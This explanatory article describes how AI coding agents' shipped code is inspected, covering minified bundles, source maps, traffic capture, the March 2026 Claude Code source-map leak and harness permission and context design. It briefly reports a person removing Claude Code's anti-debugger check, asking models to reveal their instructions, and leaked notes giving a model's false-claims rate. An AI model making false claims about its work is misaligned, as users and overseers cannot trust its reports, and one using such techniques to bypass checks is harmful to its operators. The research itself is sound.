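# What the shipped code and configuration of AI agents reveal about them

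## What an AI agent ships to its users and what stays on the vendor's servers

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it repeatedly take actions, such as running commands or editing files. Coding agents are the best-known kind. A programmer describes a bug, and the agent searches the project, edits files and runs the tests until they pass. Vendors usually keep the model on their own servers, but much of the surrounding software has to run where the user's files are, so they ship it as a package, an editor extension or an app. Anyone who installs the product has a copy of that software and can read it, though the effort this takes varies.

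### The parts and their names

The *model* is the trained network, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that takes in text and produces text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, defines the *harness* as everything in an agent except the model. The harness includes, for example, the code that runs a test command and passes the output back to the model. The *client* is the part of the product that runs on the user's machine, such as the `claude` program that a developer starts in a terminal to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The harness and the client often overlap, but a vendor can also run the harness on its own servers, so that the user's machine runs little more than a web page.

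The *system prompt* contains the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) prints the complete 33-line system prompt of Ark, a small teaching agent. Valente added one line, which forbids edits to any file the model has not read, after the model produced patches for files it had never opened. A *tool definition* gives the name, description and parameters of an action that the model can request. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, defines a tool named `shell`, whose parameters include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

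A *configuration file* holds settings or instructions that change what an agent does in a given project. For example, an AGENTS.md file can give the command that runs the project's tests. A *feature flag* is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off, and the vendor can set it when building the program or later from a server. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 54 built-in tools in one version of that product, of which 19 always load and the other 35 depend on flags and on the type of user.

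An agent's code may reach users as a *minified bundle*, which is program code merged into few files and stripped of comments and meaningful names. A function its programmer called `countFailedTests` might become `a7`. The code still runs, and a patient reader can still work out what it does. A *source map* is a debugging file that links minified code to the original source and may contain that source in full. In March 2026, a source map in Claude Code's package exposed the product's readable source, as Slashdot's *Claude Code's Source Code Leaks Via npm Source Maps* reported. Bundles, source maps, apps and settings files are all *shipped artefacts*, files that reach users or the public with the product.

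### One request, from keyboard to model and back

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test" into Codex CLI. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account from inside OpenAI, describes the traffic between the developer's machine and OpenAI's servers in enough detail to tell which side holds each piece of code or text that determines what the agent does.

1. On the user's machine, the client collects the text for the model. It takes the base instructions from a file bundled with the program, unless the user's settings name another file. It adds the tool definitions, a note on which folders and network connections the agent's commands may use, any standing instructions of the user's own, the current folder and, last, the request itself.
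2. On the server, OpenAI's software turns this material into a prompt. The server fixes the order of the opening items: a system message, the tool definitions and the instructions. The client supplied the wording of the tools and the instructions, but the server supplies the system message, so reading the client does not reveal it.
3. On the server, the model runs. Its output is a request to use the shell tool with a command such as `npm test`, along with its reasoning, which comes back as a readable summary and an encrypted block. The client stores the block and returns it with the next request, but only the server can decrypt it.
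4. On the user's machine, the harness determines whether the command may run. In Claude Code, Liu and colleagues found, rules that deny an action override rules that ask the user, and those override rules that allow it. An action that matches no rule goes to the user for a decision.
5. On the user's machine, the command runs. The client adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the server again.
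6. The exchange continues, through an edit to the file and another run of the tests, until the model's output contains a plain message and no tool request. Code on the user's machine treats that message as the end of the turn, though the model on the server produced it.

Some checks run partly in the client and partly on the vendor's servers. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, the client sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, where a server compares it with a blocklist, according to the *Data usage* page of Claude Code's documentation. Someone reading the client's code could find the check and the setting that disables it, but not the blocklist.

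The division between client and server also changes over time. A long conversation can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. Codex at first handled this by asking the model for a summary, using instructions that shipped with the client and that anyone with the program could read. By January 2026 it had switched to a server function that returns a shortened conversation containing an encrypted item. An outsider can see the call to this function, but not how it shortens the conversation or what the encrypted item contains.

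Code that the model writes during a session doesn't fit well into either category. Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode* describes an experimental feature in which the model writes JavaScript that makes several tool calls, and Claude Code runs it in the user's session. The code that controls these calls is then on the user's machine, but it isn't in any shipped file.

Users normally can't see the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the training data or any filters the vendor runs on its servers. Some developers publish their weights, though, so users can download them and run the model themselves. Valente tried this with two Qwen models, then moved Ark to a commercial model because the local ones followed the required format poorly.

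The size of an agent's visible part is a poor guide to how much of the agent's behaviour it accounts for. Barbaste and colleagues point to Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines, whose reported scores at repairing real software faults fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The scores are the makers' own and come from different models and dates, but they suggest that a strong model needs little around it for such work. However, according to OpenAI figures in Pixel Magazine's *OpenAI liberta Harness, o motor open source do agente Codex* (2026), changes to the harness alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. The changes concerned how much earlier reasoning the model retains and how the harness compresses the conversation. So the visible part can matter a great deal, at least on long problems where the model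 depends on what the harness has kept.

### What an outsider can see, by type of product

OpenAI built the Codex web app, command-line program, editor extension and macOS app on a single harness (Chen, 2026, *Unlocking the Codex harness*), which makes them convenient to compare. They differ in where that harness runs. The editor and desktop versions carry a compiled copy of it, while the web version starts it in a container, an isolated environment on a remote computer, according to panqiwei's summary of Chen's post, also titled *Unlocking the Codex Harness*. The phone version relays to a harness running elsewhere, according to *Codex Inside ChatGPT* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a developer's blog.

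Since September 2026 OpenAI has also sold the harness as a cloud service, the Agents API, for use in other companies' products, according to *OpenAI把Codex“拆开卖了”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's products are split in a similar way. Claude Code runs locally, but its web sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages. Organisations install Claude Science, a research tool, on their own computers, while Anthropic supplies the models, as Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* explains.

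| Type of product | What reaches the user | What an outsider can read | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line agent (Codex CLI, Claude Code) | The harness | The loop, built-in instructions, tool definitions, permission checks and flag names; also session records, which Claude Code keeps as plain text for 30 days by default | The model, the server's own instructions, server-side filters |
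| Editor extension (Codex) | The extension and a compiled copy of the harness | Much the same, with more work where the code is compiled, plus the code that connects agent and editor | As for the command-line agent |
| Desktop app (Codex for macOS, Claude Science) | An installed program; in Codex's case, with the harness inside | Instructions and logic in the installed files | As for the command-line agent |
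| Phone app (Codex through ChatGPT) | An interface to a harness on another machine | Screens, settings and the messages that the app exchanges | The model and, from the phone alone, the harness |
| Web client (Codex, Claude Code on the web) | Scripts that draw the page | Interface code and the browser's traffic | The model and the running harness, with its instructions and settings |
| Fully hosted agent (Agents API) | Documentation and an address for requests | Requests and replies | Nearly everything else |

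Readers can sometimes learn about a product in one row from the code of a product in another. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, and the web app uses the same harness, so readers of that code also learn a good deal about the web version. They can't learn everything this way, because the vendor can give the hosted copy different settings and some clients receive part of their instructions from a server. Vendors can also start letting customers run a hosted product themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic began a private beta in which customers run its Managed Agents, until then a hosted service, on their own premises or in their own cloud (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026).

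### Inspection and other sources of knowledge

Inspecting a shipped artefact means examining the files that came with a product. Static inspection means reading the code and settings without running them. Researchers can add traffic capture, which records what their own copy of a client sends and receives. Outsiders also learn about agents in four other ways, and the reliability of a claim about an agent depends on the method used.

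The vendor's documents can describe the server side, which no client file shows. Anthropic's documentation, for instance, gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers' data. Outsiders have to trust the company on that figure because they cannot check it in the client. Vendors also choose how much to document. Liu and colleagues turned to source code because Anthropic publishes guidance for users but no detailed description of the architecture.

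A deliberate open-source release gives the reader meaningful names, comments and permission to reuse the code. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) lists the loop, the tools, the terminal display and the extension system among the published parts of its coding agent. The release followed complaints. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, one user had watched the program upload SSH keys (login credentials for other computers) and a password database. The company disabled the upload feature before it published the code. Readers can use the repository to study the agent from July 2026 onward, but only the older files could show exactly what the earlier program contained.

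Products move both ways between open and closed. Barbaste and colleagues listed Grok Build as closed in their survey of the market as of 10 July 2026, but its source was released five days later. Google developed Gemini CLI openly but ships its successor, Antigravity CLI, as a compiled program without source.

Valente tested Ark's behaviour by giving it ten small maintenance jobs, and it completed eight. In one failure, the repair passed every test the agent could see, but a hidden test showed that the repaired code raised the wrong kind of error. Someone reading Ark's system prompt would not have predicted this failure. Valente acknowledges that the results are limited because each task ran once and the same model can respond differently the next time.

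A user can also ask the model for its instructions. The model receives the server's system message as text, so its answer could include wording that appears in no client file. But the model may omit, reword or invent lines. A reader can check the client's part of the prompt against the shipped file, but an outsider normally has nothing to check the server's part against, so the answer is little more than a lead on what that part contains.

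### A package that anyone may download

Claude Code is harder to classify. Anyone can download its package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript programs, but the code inside was minified, and Anthropic did not offer it for people to read. The package file for version 2.1.41 makes `cli.js` the program that runs and includes a script that blocks unauthorised publishing of the package. Its licence field refers to the README instead of naming an open-source licence. *Anthropic Claude Terms*, a notice that accompanies redistributed copies, classes Claude Code as proprietary software under Anthropic's own terms.

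Reading that package is inspection. Unlike an open-source release, a public download does not come with general permission to reuse the code. The vendor also wrote the file for a computer to run, not as documentation.

The package has since become harder to read. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 17 April 2026, when version 2.1.113 replaced the bundled JavaScript with a native binary, a program compiled for one type of computer. A copy of the later version 2.1.237 at Tech Dev Notes, under *install.cjs*, lists eight small files, including an installer that puts the binary in place. The binary still contains JavaScript. An article on DEV Community describes the executable as about 95 megabytes of Bun, the software that runs the program, and about 5 megabytes of minified code, which a reader now has to extract before reading it.

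The readable source that leaked in March 2026 is separate from the minified package, and researchers describe its status differently. Liu and colleagues, who worked from version 2.1.88, call it "publicly available". Barbaste and colleagues call it a circulated snapshot, meaning a copy of the code at one version and date. Valente, writing in August, still counts Claude Code among the products whose makers do not disclose their implementations. These descriptions are compatible, because Anthropic never chose to publish the source but people can still obtain it. A file counts as a shipped artefact if it reached the public with the product, even if the vendor did not intend it to. Whether people may legally copy or republish it is a separate question. Barbaste and colleagues caution, about their own findings, that the March source may no longer match the program in use, which had reached version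 2.1.206 by July.

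## How shipped code is recovered and read

In early 2026 anyone could download Claude Code's package from npm and open its 13 megabytes of program code in a text editor within a minute. Understanding the code took far longer. Some methods for doing so need only a single command, while others need considerable skill. Outsiders usually combine several, because they can often use one method to answer a question they couldn't answer with another.

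### Unpacking a package and searching its text

Running `npm pack` with a package's name and version downloads the same compressed archive that npm fetches when a user installs the package. Unpacking it yields the program file, a manifest that specifies what npm should run, the licence and whatever else the vendor included. Extensions for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, take even less work because the editor keeps each one unpacked in a folder on the user's machine.

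Unpacking can miss the program altogether, as it does when a reader unpacks only Claude Code's current npm package. A vendor's public repository can also lack most of the code. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) counts only about 279 files in Anthropic's claude-code repository on GitHub, mostly scripts and settings, and more than 4,600 in the code that leaked in March 2026.

Once the files are open, the easiest step is to search them for readable text. A minifier can rename functions freely, but changing text that the program displays or sends would change what the program does. System prompts, tool descriptions, error messages, web addresses and the names of settings therefore survive. Searching for a phrase such as "You are" often turns up a prompt within seconds.

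The search does not show when the program uses a passage, or whether it uses it at all. The program also assembles many prompts from pieces while it runs, so their full text appears nowhere in the file. Programmers can hide a word from a search on purpose, too. Claude Code's source writes the names of some cartoon pets as character codes. One of those names was also a secret model name, and an automatic check looked for it in every build. The codes prevented the check from finding the name, and would have prevented an outsider's search from finding it.

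### Restoring structure to a minified bundle

To follow the logic, a reader has to turn the bundle back into something like ordinary code. The easy part is adding line breaks and indentation, which a formatter can do. In *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, a talk given six months before the leak, Zechner (2025) demonstrated this on Claude Code with a short script that backed up `cli.js`, formatted it and opened it in an editor. Claude Code was written to quit if someone attached a debugger, a tool that pauses running code so a person can examine it. Zechner found that check in the formatted code and removed it, and could then watch the program run.

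Formatting leaves every function with a name like `a7`. To recover more, readers use software that parses the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its statements and expressions. They can then split the bundle into its original modules and rename a function throughout once they work out what it does. The result is readable but only approximates the original source, because the new names are guesses and it lacks the original comments and any code that the vendor's build left out.

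### GitHub Copilot's extension in 2022

GitHub Copilot began by suggesting the next lines of code as a programmer typed. It was not yet an agent, but it already had a client on the user's machine and a model on a server. In 2022 a developer wanted to know how its suggestions could mention functions from a user's other files, which the model had never seen in training.

The developer split the extension's main file into modules and tidied each one with syntax-tree transformations. SourcePulse's *copilot-explorer* describes the resulting tool, which lets anyone browse version 1.57.7193 and see how its modules depend on one another. Some of the module names came from Codex, then the name of an OpenAI model for writing code rather than an agent.

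Before each request, the extension looked through other files in the same programming language, cut them into windows of 60 lines and copied the most similar windows into the prompt. It also used a small statistical model to decide whether a request was worth sending. This model had 11 inputs, such as the last character before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Its weights were in the extension, so outsiders could read them, unlike those of the large model on the server.

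The code also helped to explain GitHub's published claim that Copilot wrote 40% of its users' code in popular languages. After a user accepted a suggestion, the extension checked five times, from 15 seconds to 10 minutes later, whether the suggestion was still there. It counted a suggestion as still there if less than half of its wording had changed.

The code captured a sample of the user's surrounding work 30 seconds after each accepted or rejected suggestion, and a privacy setting let users opt out of sending it. The developer both read the code and logged the data just before it left the machine, and confirmed that the setting worked in version 1.57. The developer later checked version 1.65 too.

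Other conclusions were less certain. GitHub could switch many options from its servers as part of experiments, and the developer couldn't always tell whether a function was live, planned or abandoned. The logs also contained a model name, "cushman-ml", which the developer took as a strong hint that Copilot used a model with 12 billion parameters, not the 175 billion many people assumed. Nothing in the client could confirm this inference from the name.

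SourcePulse's *copilot-analysis* describes a second reading of the same extension by another developer, who restored its structure with Babel, a common tool for transforming JavaScript. Microsoft made part of this work unnecessary in June 2025, when it released the Copilot Chat client under an open-source licence, although the original extension for inline suggestions was still closed at that point. Willison (2025), in *microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat*, noted the release and looked first for the prompts.

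### How a source map gives back the original files

When a minified program fails, the error report may point to column 48,213 of line 1, which doesn't help its developers find the fault. A source map translates that position into a line of an original file. Vendors can use source maps without publishing them. According to Penligent, the error-reporting service Sentry advises customers to upload their maps to it privately.

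A toy example shows what a map contains. Suppose a programmer writes this file and saves it as `src/count.js`:

```
// Skipped tests count as failures.
function countFailedTests(total, passed) {
  if (INTERNAL) logToTeam(total);
  return total - passed;
}
```

For the public version, the build sets `INTERNAL` to false. The third line can then never run, so the build tool drops it, along with the comment, and shortens the names:

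```
function a7(a,b){return a-b}
```

The build tool can write a source map at the same time:

```
{
  "version": 3,
  "sources": ["src/count.js"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// Skipped tests count as failures.\nfunction countFailedTests(total, passed) {\n  if (INTERNAL) logToTeam(total);\n  return total - passed;\n}\n"],
  "names": ["countFailedTests"],
  "mappings": "AACA,SAASA,QAEP"
}
```

The "sources" field lists the original files, here only one. The "mappings" field links positions in the minified code to positions in those files. Each group of letters is one link, and each letter stands for a number, stored as the difference from the previous link to save space. The second group, `SAASA`, decodes to 9, 0, 0, 9, 0. In order, these numbers mean nine columns further along the minified line, the same source file, the same original line, nine columns further along that line, and the first entry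 in "names". A debugger uses that entry to recover `countFailedTests` as the original name of `a7`.

Recovering the file requires none of this decoding, because the "sourcesContent" field holds the complete text of each file in "sources", in the same order, so that a debugger can display the original even on a machine that doesn't have it. (The `\n` marks are line breaks.) A script of about ten lines can read each text and save it under its old name. The field contains the text as the programmer wrote it, before the build tool processed it, so the recovered file includes the comment, the full names, and the line about `INTERNAL`, which appears nowhere in the minified program.

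The "sourcesContent" field of a source map, which holds the original code, is optional. If it is empty, a debugger looks for the files at the locations in "sources". These are usually folders on the vendor's own machines, so an outsider gets little more than file names and some function names. Even when the field is filled, the map normally lacks the vendor's tests and build scripts, and it may lack files that contributed nothing to the finished bundle.

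### Reading a compiled program

A native binary contains processor instructions, not source text. *Reveree* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse binaries, summarises how professional analysts work. They first identify the file's format, target processor and rough structure. Then they list its readable text and its imports, which are the outside functions it calls. Next they trace the order in which its parts run until they find the relevant functions, and finally they work out what those functions compute. Decompilers such as Ghidra and IDA translate the instructions into a higher-level language (*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, 2026). A person can follow the resulting code, though it usually has placeholder names and no comments.

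For Claude Code, a reader can skip most of this by extracting the minified JavaScript from the binary and reading it like any other bundle. That isn't possible when a program is compiled entirely to processor instructions.

Vendors commonly sign their binaries. A signature lets the operating system confirm that a file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since. Signing doesn't encrypt the file, so readers can still inspect it. But editing the program, the way Zechner edited `cli.js`, breaks the signature, and the system may then refuse to run it.

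AI models have made this work faster. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) gave nine models two small reverse-engineering tasks that human analysts had already attempted, and scored both groups' understanding by the same criteria. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well as the humans on both tasks, and much faster. The humans kept returning to functions they had already read, while the strongest models jumped around the program, fetched a lot of it and rarely reread anything. According to the paper, large programs will require better navigation and a lasting record of findings, not just a bigger context window. A 100-megabyte agent binary is large by that standard, and a model's account of one still needs checking against the code.

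### Capturing traffic and comparing versions

A client's code shows which messages it could send. To record the ones it actually sends, researchers run their own copy of the client and route its traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between client and server. The client encrypts its messages, but researchers control the machine and can usually make the client trust the proxy, which can then decrypt them.

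*Takedown* (2025), a security study of several coding agents, used this method on agents that did not let the user choose the model's address. The researchers gave each agent a set of test prompts, plus some to make it run terminal commands and edit files. The recordings contain the messages between the agent and the model, including text that the client assembled during the session, which a search of the files would not have found whole.

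A recording of an agent's traffic covers only what happened in that session, so it misses any function that never ran or that the vendor had switched off for that user. It also misses anything the server adds after the message arrives. *Takedown* found that traffic showed how agents behaved but not how they were built, so it examined code as well. It started with open-source agents and used their similarities to closed agents to navigate the closed agents' code. Some of the agents ran partly on the vendors' servers, and for those it had to rely on traffic.

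Comparing versions depends less on skill than on having kept the old copy. Barbaste and colleagues had saved the code of eight agents for the April 2026 edition of their study, and in July they compared it with the current releases. They found that Codex had adopted, word for word, Claude Code's names for hooks, the points at which a user's own scripts can run, and had added a function that imports a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. Neither release alone would have shown when Codex made these changes. After the comparison, the researchers also had to substantially revise three of their April observations, so a description of an agent can go out of date within three months.

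Minified code is messier to compare across versions, because a build tool may assign different short names each time and produce thousands of meaningless differences. Readable text is less affected, so people who track a product's instructions across versions concentrate on it. Comparing client files can't reveal changes the vendor made only on its servers, and the files rarely include the reason for a change.

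### The exposure of March 2026

The npm release of Claude Code 2.1.88 included a 59.8-megabyte source map, `cli.js.map`, that users were not meant to see. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, it exposed about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with added type information. *Claude Code Exposed* counts more than 4,600 files, probably including third-party libraries, which a bundle's source map normally also covers.

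Accounts differ on the release date. *Inside Claude Code* gives 30 March, while VentureBeat (2026) reported on 31 March that the release had gone live that morning. *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a forum post written soon afterwards, places it "last night". Time zones may explain this, because a release late in the evening in California would have come after midnight in New York and London.

Chaofan Shou, a security researcher and an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, was the first to point out the file publicly. VentureBeat reported that Shou's post on X was up by 4:23 a.m. New York time on 31 March. By early April it had more than 28.8 million views, according to The Hacker News (2026).

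Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* quotes a spokesperson who called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Anthropic withdrew the version and replaced it with one without source maps, according to heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026).

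Outsiders have offered a technical explanation for the leak. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* says that npm publishes everything in a project's folder that the developer hasn't excluded. Trend Micro reports that Claude Code's exclusion list, `.npmignore`, had no rule for source maps, and that Bun, which Anthropic uses to build the program, makes full source maps by default. This account is plausible but incomplete. If Bun always made a map and the rule had always been missing, the releases just before 2.1.88 should have contained maps too. Something must have changed in the build or the exclusion rules, but Anthropic did not identify the change in its statement.

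An early theory was that a known bug in Bun caused the leak. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) reports that Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, rejected this theory because the bug affected a web-page development server that Claude Code doesn't use. *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's engineering, also ruled Bun out.

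Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around Anthropic's normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. If the company is right, its normal safeguards did not catch a 60-megabyte debugging file, although listing a package's contents before release takes seconds.

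Copies spread faster than Anthropic could withdraw the original. According to a listing at Ecosyste.ms (2026), one GitHub user created a repository with the rebuilt source at 14:24 UTC on 31 March, about six hours after Shou's post. WeAreDevelopers, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports more than 41,000 forks (copies made under other GitHub accounts) by the time the package was taken down. The Hacker News later counted 82,000 forks of a single repository. These counts are a better measure of attention than of how much source code survived, because the repository that heise had first linked to soon contained what looked like a Python rewrite, and Anthropic was sending takedown notices against the copies.

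An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in February 2025, Nolan reports, and Anthropic then removed the software and took the public code down. Noqta (2026) names two versions from 2025 that contained full source maps, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, and says cached copies stayed available on npm mirrors. That may be why Axios called the 2026 leak the second, while InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* mentions reports of a third. The earlier incident drew far less attention, but anyone who kept a copy had the readable source of an early version a year before the 2026 leak.

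### Was the source in the map or in an archive?

News reports disagree about where the source code was. Axios and InfoQ report that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. BleepingComputer, in an article reposted by Fixed Intel, reports that the map itself contained all of the source code. NodeSource reports that the map contained the source text and also referred to an archive.

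The source map, `cli.js.map`, contained the source code itself in its "sourcesContent" field. According to its description, the repository listed at Ecosyste.ms was reconstructed from that field, and Trend Micro identifies the same field as the one that exposed the files. Anyone who had the package therefore had the full source, whether or not they also had an archive of it.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic also left an archive open. The claim seems to go back to Shou. SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked*, which summarises a report in The Register, attributes it to Shou, and VentureBeat notes that Shou's post linked to a hosted archive. Several later articles cite The Register, so they add little independent support. A source map has no standard field for an archive, though a "sources" entry can be a web address. Penligent compared the public posts with the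 mirrors and treated the exact route as unresolved. The archive probably existed, since people downloaded from the link, but there is little evidence that the map referred to it or that Anthropic had put it there.

### What the map added to code that was already public

Some developers thought the reaction to the leak was overdone. InfoQ quotes one who argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, since the prompts were readable in the program and the rest was available in minified form. This argument has merit. Zechner had been reading and modifying the bundle in 2025, and Axios notes that outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak. The map made little difference to someone who only wanted the system prompt.

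The source map saved a great deal of work for anyone trying to understand the whole program, because it supplied the original names, comments and division into files. Readers of the bundle would have had to guess at these or do without them. VentureBeat reports that notes in the code gave a false-claims rate of 29 to 30% for the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara, up from 16.7% for the fourth. A minifier strips comments, so outsiders could not have worked out these rates from the bundle.

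The developer quoted by InfoQ was also wrong to say that the bundle contained everything. Anthropic builds one version of Claude Code for its own staff and another for the public, and *Claude Code Exposed* describes how the build tool removes the internal parts from the public one. *Inside Claude Code* reports several unannounced features behind flags that the published build sets to false. Like the `INTERNAL` line in the toy example, these sections were preserved in the map but missing from the bundle that people had spent months studying.

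The leak also let researchers study Claude Code in this way. According to Barbaste and colleagues, a similar survey by Rombaut covered thirteen open-source agents but left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. Their own survey includes it, using the copy that circulated after March.

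## What source code shows about the construction of agents

Three studies from 2026 examined source code to learn how developers build agents. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* classifies thirteen open-source coding agents, each at one fixed version, on twelve dimensions. The dimensions fall into three groups, which cover how an agent controls its work, how it reaches tools and files, and how it manages limited resources such as the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once).

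Liu and colleagues examined a single product, Claude Code 2.1.88, in more depth and sorted their evidence into three tiers. They used Anthropic's documents to establish what the company intended. Named files and functions are the strongest evidence of what the program contains. The weakest tier is inferences from code patterns and other people's analyses. The researchers also compared Claude Code with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to see which design choices change with a product's purpose.

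Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven harnesses. Four come from companies that sell models: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The other seven are the open-source projects OpenHands, Aider, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. The researchers chose them for their differences in design, maturity and market position rather than at random. They studied the newest version of each that they could get by July 2026. For Claude Code, that was the source exposed in March. They compared the harnesses' structure by reading the code and did not measure how the agents performed.

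### The seven parts of a harness

Barbaste and colleagues divide every harness into seven subsystems. Each subsystem can be small, as in Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness with one loop and one tool.

| Subsystem | What it does | In Mini-SWE-Agent | A more elaborate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates between calling the model and carrying out its requests | A plain loop that runs until an exit message | OpenHands logs every event, so a user can replay or branch a session |
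| Model integration | Builds the prompt and communicates with the model's provider | One template, one call | Hermes has profiles for 29 providers |
| Tools and actions | Defines and executes what the model can request | One tool, the command line | Claude Code has dozens of tools and loads some definitions only on demand |
| Memory and context | Decides what the model sees and what carries over to later sessions | A message list that only grows | In Codex, a background agent extracts lessons from past sessions |
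| Safety and permissions | Allows, blocks or isolates actions | Limits on steps, cost and time | Codex combines rules, a reviewing model and isolation by the operating system |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | None | Claude Code's agents can start agents of their own |
| Extensibility | Lets users add functions | Any component with the right methods can replace a built-in one | Pi leaves most functions to extensions |

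Rombaut's twelve dimensions mostly subdivide the loop, the tools and the context. They cover safety only as isolation from the rest of the computer, and they leave out orchestration and extensions. Liu and colleagues also divide Claude Code into seven parts, but theirs include the user and the environment in which commands run. The division into seven is therefore a convenient way to organise a description rather than a finding from the code.

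### Claude Code on one task

Liu and colleagues follow the request "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts" through Claude Code's source. Their trace describes how the program handles each kind of event. In a real session, the model would choose which tools to request and whether to delegate any work.

**The loop.** Requests from a terminal, a script or an editor all go to the same function, `queryLoop()`. On each pass, it gathers the text for the model, shortens it if necessary, calls the model, checks and runs any tools the model requests, and adds the results to the conversation. As in Codex, the turn normally ends when the model replies with text alone. It can also end because the user interrupts, the session reaches a turn limit, a hook stops it or the conversation has become too long to send. Barbaste and colleagues found no automatic check for an agent that keeps repeating itself. Gemini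 CLI has one, which stops the loop after five identical tool calls.

Before the first call to the model, the harness assembles the context from the system prompt, the state of the project's version control, the tool definitions and any CLAUDE.md files. The system prompt has 12 to 15 named sections, and a marker divides them into two groups. Those before the marker stay the same across sessions, so Anthropic's servers can reuse earlier processing of that text, which saves money. Those after it change with the project and the session.

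CLAUDE.md files come from four levels: the organisation, the user, the project and the user's private notes on the project. The harness sends them as a user message instead of adding them to the system prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model will probably follow these instructions but may not, whereas the harness enforces permission rules in code. This contrast is sound, but sending the instructions in a user message explains little of it, because a model can also disregard a system prompt. If Claude Code has saved notes from earlier sessions, a model reads the headers of the note files and selects up to five files to include.

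Barbaste and colleagues count 43 tools in Claude Code, while Liu and colleagues count up to 54 and report about 42 folders of tool code. The two teams may have counted different things. Some tools appear in the model's context by name only, and the model must search for their full definitions before using them.

**The tool request.** A sensible first step is to run the test, so the model requests the `Bash` tool with the command `npm test`. The model cannot run the command itself, because it can reach the user's files and network only through such requests. The harness can start a tool before the rest of the model's reply has arrived. If the model also requests to read `auth.test.ts` and the code it tests, the harness can read both files at once. It runs actions one at a time if they might change something. It treats a tool as unsafe to run in parallel unless the tool's programmer has marked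 it as safe.

**The permission check.** Before calling the model, the harness removes any tools that the user's rules ban outright, so they never reach the model. When the model requests `npm test`, the user's hooks can block or rewrite the command. The harness then applies the permission rules. A broad rule against all shell commands overrides a narrow rule that allows `npm test`.

If no rule determines the outcome, it depends on the permission mode. The default mode asks the user. The `acceptEdits` mode allows file edits in the project but still asks before running `npm test`. The `auto` mode uses a separate model call to judge the command in light of the conversation. An approved command may still run in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network. If the harness refuses a command, it gives the model the reason, and the model can try another approach.

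Liu and colleagues count seven layers of safety in Claude Code, while Barbaste and colleagues count three. One of the seven is that Claude Code does not restore earlier approvals when a user resumes a session. This may prevent stale approvals from carrying over, but it doesn't add another check on each command. The count depends on how the researchers divide the code, so it is a poor measure of protection.

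**Shortening the context.** Suppose the test prints thousands of lines. Before every model call, the harness can apply five stages of shortening, beginning with the cheapest:

1. *Budget reduction* replaces an oversized tool result with a reference to it.
2. *Snip* removes older parts of the conversation.
3. *Microcompact* makes smaller cuts, some of them planned around text that the server has already processed.
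4. *Context collapse* gives the model a condensed view of the conversation, while the program keeps the full history.
5. *Auto-compact* asks the model to summarise the conversation and continues from the summary.

Auto-compact runs only if the earlier stages leave too much text. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it starts when the conversation is within 13,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of the usable limit, and it can put up to five files back into the context afterwards. Repairing one test would probably need only the first stage. The user can see auto-compact's summary, but context collapse leaves no visible sign. Some stages depend on feature flags, so a reader of the code can't tell which of them run for a particular customer.

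Before changing the login code, the model can use the `Agent` tool to start a subagent to investigate it. The subagent runs the same loop with a separate context window. The built-in Explore subagent can search and read files but lacks the tools for writing and editing them. By default, a subagent doesn't receive the earlier conversation, so the main agent has to give it complete instructions. The subagent returns only its final text, which keeps dozens of search results out of the main conversation. But delegation can increase total token use. Liu and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that teams of agents in plan mode use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session.

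To edit the file, the model supplies the old text and its replacement. The old text must occur exactly once in the file, or the edit fails with an error. After a successful edit, the model can request another run of `npm test` and, if the test passes, finish with a message to the user.

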